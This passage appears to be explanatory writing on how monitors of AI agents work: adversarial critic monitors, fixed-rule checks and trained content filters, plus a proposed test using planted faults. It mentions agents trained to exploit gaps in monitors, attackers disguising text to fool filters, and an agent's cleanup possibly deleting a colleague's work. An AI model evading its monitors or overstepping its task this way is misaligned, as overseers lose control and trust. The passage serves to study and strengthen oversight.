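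A monitor assigned to argue against the agent also depends on its maker, who writes its instructions and can soften them. If it is rewarded for blocking actions, it has an incentive to exaggerate their faults. A judge who hears an objection to every action may get used to overruling objections, which would be as lenient as having no opponent.

A fixed rule, such as a comparison of two account numbers, is the hardest kind of monitor to influence, because it ignores the agent's explanation and who wrote what. A trained content filter is easier to influence because it reads text, which attackers can disguise. Training can produce an agent that exploits gaps in either kind, as it did with the probe, and the maker still chooses the rules and thresholds. A fixed rule also can't determine whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" covered a colleague's work on the server.

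The studies of persuasion, authorship and training didn't compare a neutral monitor, an opponent and a fixed filter on the same actions. A developer could do so by giving all three the same planted faults and sound actions, with and without the agent's explanation. If the opponent resists siding with the agent, the explanation should change its judgments of the faults less than it changes the neutral monitor's, and the opponent should still approve the sound actions. The explanation also won't change the judgments of an opponent that objects equally to everything, but only because that opponent no longer distinguishes faults from sound actions.
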